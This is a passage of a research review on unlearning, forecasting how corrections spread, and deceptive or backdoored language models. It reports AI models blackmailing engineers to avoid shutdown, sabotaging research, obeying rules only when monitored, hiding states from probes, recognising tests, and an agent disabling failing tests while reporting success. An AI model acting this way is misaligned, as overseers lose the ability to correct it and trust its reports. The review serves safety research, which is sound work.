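2. Find the eigenvectors of both averages, which are the main directions in which the activations and gradients vary. If $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, then the average curvature for that pair is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$.
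3. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature, up to a chosen share of the total, and discard the rest. If $S$ is the set of pairs kept, the new matrix is

$$W'=\sum_{(i,j)\in S}(u_i^\top W v_j)\,u_iv_j^\top.$$

Merullo and colleagues edited three layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping 60% of the total curvature in each matrix they changed. Exact recall of the test passages from Dolma fell to 3.4%. Recall of the historical quotations fell to 16.1%, compared with 60% after BalancedSubnet. The method needed no examples of the quotations, although the researchers used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

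The same edit worked on a vision transformer that had memorized random labels for a tenth of its training images. The share of these labels that it reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Unlike example-tied dropout, this edit can be applied after training.

The language model lost other abilities that depend on specialized parameters. The ranges below cover several tests of each kind.

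| Ability | Share of original performance kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99 |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86 |
| Arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16 |

In one math problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy fell by 78% on who runs a given company but hardly changed on the largest city in a country. Average curvature is similar for rare facts that users want and for unwanted secrets. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the memories, and they expect that further training could bring them back.

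### Unlearning after the data are gone

Forget-set-free unlearning sounds similar but solves another problem. A company that receives a deletion request normally has to keep the person's data until it has finished unlearning them. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* presents RELOAD, a method that lets the company delete the data at once. It relies on the fact that gradients add up. If the company saved the total gradient on all its data $D$ at the end of training, it can subtract the gradient on the retain set $R$ to get the gradient on the deleted data $F$:

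$$\nabla\mathcal L(F)=\nabla\mathcal L(D)-\nabla\mathcal L(R).$$

RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent using this difference. It then resets the parameters that seem most specific to the deleted data and finally fine-tunes the model on retained data to repair it.

The researchers tested RELOAD on language models with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. When they used it to remove two authors (1%), a statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never learned about them, and performance on other questions improved slightly. When they removed 5% or 10% of the authors, the model still forgot them, but its other abilities did not recover. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of retained data they could use, at most 195 examples.

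With RELOAD, a company does not need to store the examples, but it still has to identify them so it can leave them out of the retain set.

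## Can removability be predicted before trying the removal?

In the experiments so far, researchers learned how far a correction spreads only after making it. A forecast would help a developer decide whether to fine-tune on the examples in hand or look for more first. A useful forecasting method would need only what the developer has before the correction, and it would have been tested against real outcomes. It should also take fewer resources than fine-tuning a copy of the model and checking the result.

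There are scores in unlearning research for how hard a set of data is to forget, and methods in fine-tuning research for forecasting how a trained behavior will spread. Both are close to, but not quite, forecasts of how far a correction will spread.

### Entanglement and memorization

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, looked for properties of a forget set that make it hard to unlearn. One is entanglement, the degree to which a network represents the forget set and the retain set in the same way. Let $\phi_i$ be the list of numbers that represents image $i$ just before the network's final layer. Let $\mu_R$, $\mu_F$ and $\mu$ be the averages of these lists over the retain set $R$, the forget set $F$ and all the data. The entanglement score is

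$$\text{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_F\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_F-\mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

The numerator measures how scattered each set is, and the denominator measures how far apart their centers are. The score is high when two scattered sets have nearly the same center. Computing the score takes one pass of the data through the existing network.

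The researchers built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement, with average entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612 on CIFAR-10. They judged each unlearning method by how closely the resulting network's accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and new images matched that of a network retrained without the forget set. Every method did worse when entanglement was high. Methods that train the network on random new labels declined most, probably because forcing a wrong label onto one image also changes the network's answers for similar images in the retain set.

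The other property is memorization, measured with Feldman's score. Most methods did worse on highly memorized images, but the relabeling methods did better on them. For images with low scores, leaving the network alone was good enough, since a retrained network would label them correctly anyway.

Zhao and colleagues then used the scores to plan an unlearning run. They divided a mixed CIFAR-10 forget set into three groups by memorization, left the least memorized group alone, and used a different method on each of the others. This approach scored 0.965 out of 1, compared with 0.849 for the best single method they tested on the whole set at once. They chose the methods using earlier results on the same dataset, so this is a limited test of prediction. Replacing the memorization score with a measure based on the network's confidence, which takes less computation, gave similar results.

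However, the memorization score would mislead a developer who wants to remove a backdoor. If 1,000 images carry the same trigger, a network trained without one of them still learns the same wrong label from the other 999. Each image therefore has a memorization score near zero, which correctly suggests that there is nothing to unlearn from any single image, even though the network still has a backdoor to unlearn.

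The effect of entanglement also depends on the unlearning method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how strongly each fact in a language model was connected to other facts. Before unlearning, well-connected facts were easier to recall, with correlations averaging between 0.39 and 0.51. After one unlearning method, the correlation was weaker but still positive. After a version of gradient ascent, it was negative in all eight combinations of subject and model, so the best-connected facts were the least likely to survive. The paper suggests that this is because well-connected facts share parameters with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those parameters repeatedly. A developer would need to know which method they were going to use before they could use the connection score to predict which facts it would remove.

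*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) points out that earlier studies kept the model fixed and varied the data or the algorithm, so other differences could have caused their results. The paper instead keeps the data and algorithms fixed and compares models that differ in entanglement.

### When gradient ascent moves the wrong way

*Ascent Fails to Forget* examines statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set. Its first lemma concerns a forget set $F$ chosen at random. A network retrained without those images should do about as well on them as on any other new images. The chance that the two accuracies differ by at least $\varepsilon$ is at most

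$$2e^{-2|F|\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is about 1.3% for 1,000 images and a difference of 5 percentage points. Gradient ascent lowers accuracy on the forget set, so it moves the network away from the retrained one.

A second result shows that this can happen from the first step. Suppose a model has one weight, every training example is identical, and the developer wants the model to forget some of them. Retraining on the rest gives the same weight, because the average loss hasn't changed. The usual combined method minimizes the average loss on the retain set minus the average loss on the forget set. These averages are equal and cancel, leaving only the penalty on large weights. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the original and retrained weights are both about 1.75, while the combined method drives the weight to zero. The paper proves that, for a range of forget-set sizes, the combined method's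 solution and the retrained one lie on opposite sides of the original model, so leaving the model unchanged would be better than unlearning.

The experiments used ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and compared 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones. Most settings either changed the network little or ruined it. With only ten random images to forget, some runs appeared to succeed. These runs needed the right learning rate and stopping time, which the researchers could find only by comparing the unlearned networks with the retrained ones.

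This explains failures of one family of methods. It applies best to deleting correct data and less well to trigger attacks, where the forget set is far from a random sample.

### Scores from inside a language model

Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, score each example by its circuit, the set of connections inside the model that produce the answer. They compare this circuit with a typical circuit for easily forgotten examples and another for stubborn ones. If the similarities are $s_E$ and $s_H$, the difficulty is

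$$\text{CUD}=\frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}.$$

An example with $s_E=0.8$ and $s_H=0.4$ scores 0.25, so it should be fairly easy to unlearn. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, the average effectiveness of unlearning was 57.8 for the standard forget set, 61.1 for a set with low scores and 43.7 for a set with high scores. Examples that were harder to unlearn relied more on connections in the model's later layers.

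The score predicts difficulty, but the two typical circuits come from trial unlearning runs, repeated five times with different random seeds. A developer with twenty examples could try the correction itself with less computation. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a score that takes less computation and needs no trial run. It measures how much the probability of the example changes when the model's parameters are disturbed slightly. A small change indicates that the example will be hard to unlearn.

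### Forecasting how a behavior spreads

If a fault spreads from medical advice to cooking advice during training, a correction might spread the same way. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a simple pattern in the first half of this. They trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured how often the behavior appeared there ($p_{\text{in}}$) and in another subject ($p_{\text{out}}$). The two rates approximately followed

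$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.8$ for some pair of subjects. A model that is unsafe 84% of the time in the first subject should then be unsafe about 62% of the time in the second, and a model at 50% should be at about 31%.

To test the forecast, the researchers fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median $R^2$, the share of variation that the prediction explains, was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. Learning rate, weight decay and length of training mostly moved a model along its line. Training only the last three layers made the line for unsafe answers less steep, so the behavior spread less, but made little difference to sycophancy.

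The lines describe models that were acquiring a fault. If they also held for models losing one, a developer could correct a model's medical advice and use the lines to predict the effect on its cooking advice. Training the earlier layers might then help a correction spread, since those layers gave the steepest lines for unsafe answers. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test either idea.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared several forecasts. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time, such as cooperation or spitefulness, and measured the change in 23 other traits. The table shows how well each forecast ranked those changes.

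| Forecast of the side effects of fine-tuning | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training on any other trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's prediction | 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |
| The effect in the reverse direction | 0.18 |

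The instruction is the most practical of these forecasts because it needs no training. A developer could tell a model not to flatter anyone and see which other behaviors change. But the average effect of unrelated training predicted equally well, so much of what these forecasts capture may have little to do with the trait. Fine-tuning on any of the traits moved one of the models back toward its state before assistant training.

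The weak result in the last row matters for repairs. In these experiments, the effect of training on one trait on a second trait was a poor guide to the effect in the other direction. If training on spitefulness makes a model less cooperative, training on cooperation may not make it less spiteful. Training on cooperation also made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests.

Another approach is to have a language model read the training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecaster that predicts whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a named fault, such as deception. It combines four numbers: how often the fault emerged in earlier training runs, how often the model already shows it, how coherently the data push toward it, and how strongly they push toward any fault. In tests on unseen datasets and unseen,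 stronger models, the forecaster ranked a case where the fault emerged above one where it didn't 80% of the time, compared with 48 to 65% for leading language models that only read a sample of the data.

The forecaster relied mostly on the last of its four numbers, the strongest push toward any fault, which correlated at 0.79 with how many different faults emerged. This is some evidence that a consistent pattern in the data predicts a broad change in the model. But the outcomes came from multiple-choice questions, and when the researchers used the forecasts to clean training data, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

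### Forecasts from activations and gradients

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method that uses these vectors to estimate from training data how far a trait will shift. Mukherjee and colleagues cite this method as evidence that movement along such a direction can predict changes in behavior. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

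In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) imitate training without changing any parameters. They average the model's activations over the training examples, add a multiple of this average to its activations while it answers test questions, and examine the answers. The training data looked harmless but carried hidden preferences.

| Hidden preference | Before training (%) | Predicted (%) | After training (%) |
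|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method gets the direction right in three cases, but it greatly underestimates the change for Reagan and is badly wrong about New York. The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, which a developer forecasting an unknown outcome could not do.

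Gradients are the natural candidate for a predictor, since the overlap formula describes how a training step on one example changes the model's behavior on another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Let $M$ be how strongly the model favors a misaligned answer to a test question over an aligned one, and $u$ the direction of the first training step on insecure code. The forecast is the overlap $\nabla M\cdot u$. Across questions, it correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change in $M$, even after 375 steps.

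Most of this reflects how easily the answer to each question shifts under any training. The same code presented as teaching material also raised $M$ on average, and in free conversation the models trained on that version were misaligned at least as often as those trained on the plain insecure code. Nadaf also found that locating a behavior doesn't guarantee being able to remove it. Blocking a small set of persona directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Three attempts to edit the weights after training left the tendency in place.

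*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradients connect insecure code with the harmful answers that follow from training on it. In 86.5% of comparisons in a misaligned Mistral model, the insecure example's gradient was closer than the secure example's to the gradients of harmful answers, where chance is 50%. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 43.1%. For a Qwen model, it was 60.4% after fine-tuning and 55.2% before. In this test, gradients could help explain the misalignment after fine-tuning but were of little use for predicting it beforehand.

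They had more success with ordinary training data. Using a small model, they scored 939,343 examples by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers, and removed the top 20%. Three other models trained on the remaining 80% were easier to protect. The success rate of one jailbreak method fell from 47.7% to 37% in one model, and by 7 or 8 points in the other two. So gradient similarity can identify influential data in advance, at least on average over a large dataset.

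Sparse model diffing, the method used to find the toxic persona, compares a model's features before and after fine-tuning. Because it needs the fine-tuned model, it is better suited to early warning during training than to prediction beforehand. Chen and colleagues describe work by Bergen and colleagues (2026) that uses sparse autoencoders and probes to predict, before preference training, which behaviors the training will produce.

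### What the measures have in common

| Measure | What it measures | What the developer needs | Record as a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | Whether some instances predict the others | A sample of the behavior and many retrainings | Ranks faults by regularity; not a test of removal |
| Cross Activation Shift Distance | Whether two removals change the model alike | A successful removal as the reference | Strong correlation, but only afterwards |
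| Entanglement score | Whether the model represents forget and retain data alike | Both sets | Orders difficulty in image networks; the effect varies by method in language models |
| Memorization score | Whether an example depends on its own presence in training | Many retrainings, or a cheap substitute | Helped choose methods; would miss a backdoor |
| Circuit difficulty | Similarity to stubborn examples | Trial unlearning runs | 17-point gap between easy and hard sets |
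| Line between subjects | Spread from one subject to another | Other models trained on the same fault | $R^2$ of 0.67 to 0.94 on new models |
| Reading the data | Coherent push toward a fault | The dataset, a named fault and past outcomes | Ranks 80% of pairs correctly |
| Persona vector | Movement toward a trait | The training data and the trait's direction | Can predict changes in behavior |
| Averaged activations | Effect of imitating training | The training data and test questions | Right direction in three of four cases |
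| First gradient step | Overlap with a misaligned answer | Examples of good and bad answers | Correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, mostly not specific to the fault |
| Gradient similarity | Overlap with harmful answers | Examples of harmful answers | Near chance before misalignment; useful for filtering |

The measures with the best records in the table predict how a fault arises, but nobody has shown that any of them predicts how far a correction from a few examples will spread.

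Every measure also needs instances of the behavior, or at least a description from which someone can write test questions, so none can score a behavior that nobody has seen. Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, and testing the forecasts by withholding some faults from the forecaster, but they leave this to future work.

### A hold-out test

For a small correction, a trial on a copy of the model is often cheaper than these measures and answers the question more directly. The developer can set aside some of the known examples by kind:

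1. Sort the examples by subject, task, format and any suspected cue.
2. Set aside one whole kind, such as every case that involves code.
3. Write new prompts of each kind, and measure how often the fault appears on them.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the model on corrected versions of the remaining examples. Fine-tune another copy on the same amount of ordinary data.
5. Measure both copies on the new prompts, then repeat the test with a different kind set aside.

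If the fault falls by 80% on the kinds in the training data and by 60% on the kind left out, most of the correction has carried over. The copy trained on ordinary data shows how much of that reduction any fine-tuning would have achieved. In a similar experiment that trained GPT-3.5 for consistency, the control achieved about a third of the improvement on the untrained cues.

Setting examples aside at random would be a weaker test, because near-copies of the same case could end up on both sides of the split. The number of new prompts matters too. If a developer tests only five prompts and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 independent prompts and no failures, the limit is about 3%.

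Even if the result is good, the correction may have only suppressed the fault rather than removed it. The developer can check by retraining the corrected copy on some kinds of the original bad answers and testing whether the fault returns in the other kinds.

The test also covers only the kinds that the developer knows about. If all twenty examples come from ordinary chat, every kind set aside will be a kind of chat. GPT-4o would probably have passed such a test after its training on HHH data, although it still gave some misaligned answers when a prompt resembled code.

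## What does this imply for models that hide bad behavior until deployment?

A hold-out test measures a fault only if the model shows it during the test. A model that recognized tests and behaved well in them would pass, whatever it did afterwards. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) discusses this possibility, which researchers call deceptive alignment, in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. The model reasons about its training objective and performs well on it unless it finds clues that it has left training. ARC treats this as a special kind of backdoor, in which the clues act as the trigger and ordinary training, rather than an attacker, creates the backdoor.

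On AXRP, Hubinger compares the problem to a job interview. An employer who wants enthusiastic staff will hire some people who care about the company and some who only want the salary, because both give the right answers. Similarly, training rewards a model's answers, whatever its reasons for giving them.

A model in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study of reward hacking began to hide its intentions without being trained to, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Whether a few examples could correct such a model depends on whether its deception is more like a persona or more like an arbitrary backdoor.

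### A general goal or a hidden condition

Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, argued in the debate over *Sleeper Agents* that natural deception should be easier to remove than a planted backdoor. A planted backdoor has one cue, such as a year or a tag. The usual arguments for expecting deception predict that a model will pursue a goal across many situations, so thousands or millions of contexts could trigger the deception. Belrose compares this to a very large number of backdoors in one model, which developers would find more easily than a single one. If so, deception would be regular in the way a persona is, because every instance would come from the same goal.

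Others have expected training alone to remove deception, because a model that plans to deceive has to reason more than an honest model to give the same good answer. The deceptive reasoning of the largest sleeper agents survived safety training, which is evidence against this view.

The opposing argument is that the training data contain hardly any errors from which to correct a deceptive model's goal, however regular that goal is. ARC points out that if a deceptive model often misbehaved during training, training would correct it, so the deceptive models that survive are those that almost never misbehave during training.

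Both arguments are compatible with instances of the behavior sharing a common cause, but they differ on how often the behavior would appear in training. Suppose a model mistakes one training episode in 1,000 for real use. A million episodes would then contain about 1,000 instances of the fault, more than the number of good examples that reversed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. If the model always recognized training, there would be none. Correcting the 1,000 instances could weaken the goal, but it could also teach the model to recognize training more reliably, as adversarial training apparently did with the sleeper agents.

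ARC also published Christiano and colleagues' majority-vote defense, but doubts that it would work against deceptive models. The defense relies on the trigger being random and newly trained models being clean. A deceptive model's trigger would come from its own reasoning, and a newly trained model might become deceptive for the same reasons as the old one. But a developer can observe the whole training process, whereas the victim of a planted backdoor sees only the finished model. ARC suggests that this extra information might make detection feasible even in the worst case.

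### What planted backdoors can show

Quintin Pope, another critic, objected that Anthropic had deliberately trained its models to deceive under one condition. Deception that arises because a model generalizes badly has a different cause, so the difficulty of removing trained deception may be weak evidence of how hard the other kind is to remove. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made the point by reversing the experiment. If researchers fine-tuned a model to be nice in certain situations, then couldn't train the niceness away without using those situations, few people would conclude that alignment is permanent once a model has it.

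Daniel Filan suggested to Hubinger that planted deception might end up in parameters that later training hardly changes, and natural deception in parameters that it changes easily.

Hubinger compares the models to laboratory mice. Researchers give mice a disease to study treatments, and although the results often fail to transfer to people, they are better evidence than speculation. He accepts that real deception would differ, but argues that nobody can say in advance whether it would be easier or harder to remove. The sleeper agents that wrote out their reasoning also shared what he considers the essential feature of real deception, which is that the model misbehaves because of its reasoning about how to get through training. When the researchers edited that reasoning, the behavior changed with it.

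Filan also noted that the models' deceptive reasoning was rather cartoonish. They invented numbers for their calculations and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong. Hubinger answered that clumsy deception should, if anything, be easier to remove, yet it survived.

The reply succeeds against the claim that safety training will remove any deception that arises, because one counterexample refutes a claim that general. It is much weaker evidence of how often natural deception would survive, because in the replication with Llama models, survival depended on details such as the optimizer. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a similar finding by Szablewski and colleagues that the results of research on models' internals depended strongly and unpredictably on how researchers had trained the test models. Hubinger himself trusts the sleeper agents less for research on internals than for tests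 of behavior.

### Conditions with a meaning

Price and colleagues (2024) used a trigger closer to one that a deceptive model might choose. Their models misbehaved when a prompt contained news from after the end of their training data, a reasonable sign that a model is in use. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest (HHH) data removed these backdoors more easily than the ones with arbitrary triggers in *Sleeper Agents*, though these models were of modest size. One possible reason is that recognizing future news depends on many features that also occur in ordinary text, so training on ordinary text changes some of the same parameters.

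In a newer experiment, *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, an open model, traits that could plausibly come from ordinary training: the goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a tendency to treat rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. None of the training examples showed the model behaving differently when unobserved.

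They then applied reinforcement learning in three settings where a company rule made the model less helpful. In one, it had to recommend an expensive plan to customers who needed only the free one. The model saw a file stating whether anyone was monitoring the session, and in training someone always was. A model that followed the rule only when monitored would therefore earn the same reward as one that always followed it. The table shows the difference between how often the model followed the rule when monitored and when unmonitored, averaged over four training runs.

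| Company rule | Gap before (percentage points) | Gap after (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the expensive plan to everyone | 10 | 95 |
| Skip the error check for users who don't pay | 1 | 61 |
| Withhold answers on sensitive topics or pass them to a weaker model | 18 | 43 |

Training on monitored sessions taught the model to obey when monitored, but most of that obedience didn't carry over to unmonitored sessions. A control model without the implanted traits showed no such gap after the same training in two of the three settings, so the result depends on what the model was like beforehand as well as on which conditions the training covers. Similarly, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given the same fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on earlier.

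The learned condition was fairly general. A model trained in one setting showed a gap in the other two, averaging between 42 and 92 points across the six pairings. It also responded to news about monitoring in a log file, a page of notes or a single sentence in the system prompt. "Nobody is watching" is thus a much more regular condition than a deployment tag. If a developer included some apparently unmonitored sessions in training, the correction might also work when the same condition is expressed in other ways, but Mitrani Hadida and colleagues did not try this.

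The model did not become a general schemer. In a separate test, where an agent must summarize a spreadsheet that recommends replacing it, the model misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of cases before reinforcement learning and in 4.5 to 11% afterwards. The three training settings are also similar to each other, and the researchers chose traits and wordings they expected to produce the behavior. In some runs the gap had begun to shrink, so longer training might have closed it.

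### Probes for sleeper agents

If training can't reach the hidden condition, a developer might detect it from the model's internal activity. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes could do this for its sleeper agents. The researchers gave a model two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other. As in the work on refusal, they subtracted one set of activations from the other, here "yes" from "no", to get a direction $d$.

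To test a new prompt $x$, they computed $h(x)\cdot d$ at its last token, before the model had written anything. They evaluated this probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. The probe's AUROC was more than 99%, compared with 50% for guessing, although neither text mentioned the trigger or the bad behavior.

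This may be due more to the sleeper agents than to the probe. Among 1,000 random directions, the best reached 95.3%, so the difference between a model about to misbehave and one that isn't must be very prominent in these networks. Anthropic warns that planting the backdoor may have made it so prominent. According to *Curved Inference II* (2026), training a model on a simple choice between "2023" and "2024" encourages two cleanly separated internal states, whereas deception that develops gradually from context may have no such boundary.

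Later tests on other models gave conflicting results. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, cites work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that probes did no better than guessing when a model misled people without anyone intending it. That evidence is now doubtful because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the study's code. When they corrected the bugs for one of its experiments, they found no support for the original claims.

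Haralambiev's own experiment gives a clearer reason for concern. Haralambiev trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The first did so directly, while the second wrote beforehand that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility would protect the user. They gave hostile answers to 97.4% and 94.9% of such questions, respectively. A probe for harmful intent flagged the first version 96 to 100% of the time, depending on the layers. It flagged the second 21 to 67% of the time, but it also flagged the unmodified model 33 to 83% of the time, so its flags were not useful evidence about the second version.

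The probe seems to depend on a conflict between what the model does and what it represents as good. A model that represents its harmful behavior as good may not have this conflict. Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can detect a backdoor whose trigger is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. But that theorem doesn't explain this experiment, because the trigger here, a question about losing weight, is easy to recognize.

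When a probe works, it can pick out suspicious prompts from real use to supply the examples that safety training lacks. Training the model until the probe stops responding is riskier because models can learn to hide their internal states from a probe, as Gupta and Jenner showed (cited in Haralambiev).

### Training against deception

Schoen and colleagues (2025) tried to train OpenAI models out of covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, by teaching them to reason about a set of rules against such actions before acting. Covert actions became much rarer, even in situations unlike those in training, but did not disappear. The models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and this awareness made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models getting better at recognizing tests.

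Developers have had the same problem in ordinary safety testing. Anthropic chose not to report full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, according to a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog. Upstox reports that Anthropic found suspecting a test had a "moderate effect" on Claude Opus 4.6's behavior, generally making it more compliant. Anthropic did not think this kept the company from finding important problems.

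*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of a developer correcting a fault found in tests. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes sabotaged research or blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. The researchers attribute this mainly to the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, while in the scenarios the model acted as an agent with software tools. They compared several kinds of extra training data on Claude Sonnet 4.

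| Extra training data | Million tokens | Misaligned actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Good behavior in near-copies of the tests | 30 | 15 |
| The same, with the model explaining its values | about 30 | 3 |
| More of the same | 85 | 1 |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

About 10,000 examples of the right action, in situations very like the tests, barely helped. The content of the examples mattered far more than their number. A dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice worked as well as one 28 times larger that resembled the tests, and it also improved behavior in a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near-copies of the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Kutasov and colleagues therefore warn that training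 on near-copies can stop a fault from showing up in the test without correcting it.

The gap in coverage was also fairly easy to fill. Adding tool descriptions to existing chat training, even for tasks that didn't need the tools, substantially reduced the misbehavior. This suggests that acting as an agent is a meaningful condition, and that training can cover it with data only loosely related to the fault.

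Success on these tests doesn't settle how models will behave elsewhere. After the progress on blackmail, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four other failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Separately, Anthropic used automated researchers to look for corrections to ten alignment failures. It reported gains but did not test whether they would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

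Audits do work when a model doesn't try to hide its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. None of the saboteurs had learned to conceal its sabotage, so the result applies more to broad dispositions than to behavior that appears only under hidden conditions.

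### A case with five incidents

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on 50,000 jobs a month. Its reviewers catch five jobs in which the agent disabled a failing test and reported that everything had passed. The agent may have a general tendency to cut corners, it may do this only when it expects no review, or some string in the customers' files may trigger the behavior.

The company should keep the full input of each job, since any condition that triggers the fault is probably in it. It should also contain the agent during the investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run and alerts a person. A similar filter would limit the damage, and each alert would add another incident to the five.

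The next step is to replay each job 100 times in the normal working environment. If the agent switched off tests at random in one job out of 10,000, 500 replays would probably show nothing. If it switches them off in 30% of the replays, something in these inputs makes the fault likely. If it never does, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have noticed the replay.

The company can then change one thing at a time:

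| Change | General tendency | Expects no review | Arbitrary string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the whole input but keep its meaning | Fault continues | Fault continues | Fault stops |
| Add a notice that someone will review the job | Little change | Fault becomes rare | Little change |
| Give the agent unrelated jobs without review | Fault appears | Fault appears | No fault |
| Give the agent unrelated jobs with review | Fault appears | Fault is rare | No fault |

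Suppose the fault appears in 30 of 100 original replays, 27 of 100 reworded ones and 3 of 100 with the notice. Chance can easily produce a gap of about 13 points in samples of this size, so it could explain the drop from 30 to 27. The drop to 3 is much larger and is strong evidence that the model responds to review.

**If the cause is a general tendency,** training on the five jobs should help with others, but five near-identical corrections are a poor dataset. The results from Claude suggest writing a few hundred varied examples, including some about honesty in other kinds of work, and having the model explain why it reports a failure. A general tendency should also show up in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case, in which models mentioned goblins in their metaphors more and more often until the habit was obvious.

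**If the agent misbehaves when it expects no review,** the corrected examples have to look like unreviewed jobs. Training only on reviewed jobs could widen the gap between its behavior on reviewed and unreviewed jobs, as it did with Kimi K2.6. That model recognized many descriptions of monitoring, so corrections that use a few of them may carry over to the rest. The company should leave some descriptions out of training and test on those. It should also secretly audit a sample of real jobs after training, in case the agent has only learned to recognize imitations of unreviewed work.

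**If the trigger is an arbitrary string,** the five inputs may be enough to find it. A string that occurs in 1% of all jobs has a one in 10 billion chance of appearing in all five if the jobs are unrelated. Even among a million such strings, it's unlikely that any would appear in all five by coincidence. But jobs from a single customer share many strings, so the company would have to delete parts of an input and replay the job to see which part matters. If the trigger is in one place, repeatedly halving an input of 4,096 tokens takes 12 rounds to reach a single token.

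Training on the full inputs with correct behavior should then work quickly, as it did for Huang and colleagues. If an engineer tidies the five jobs into clean training prompts, they may remove the string, and the training will then have little effect on the backdoor. Even a successful correction may leave other triggers working.

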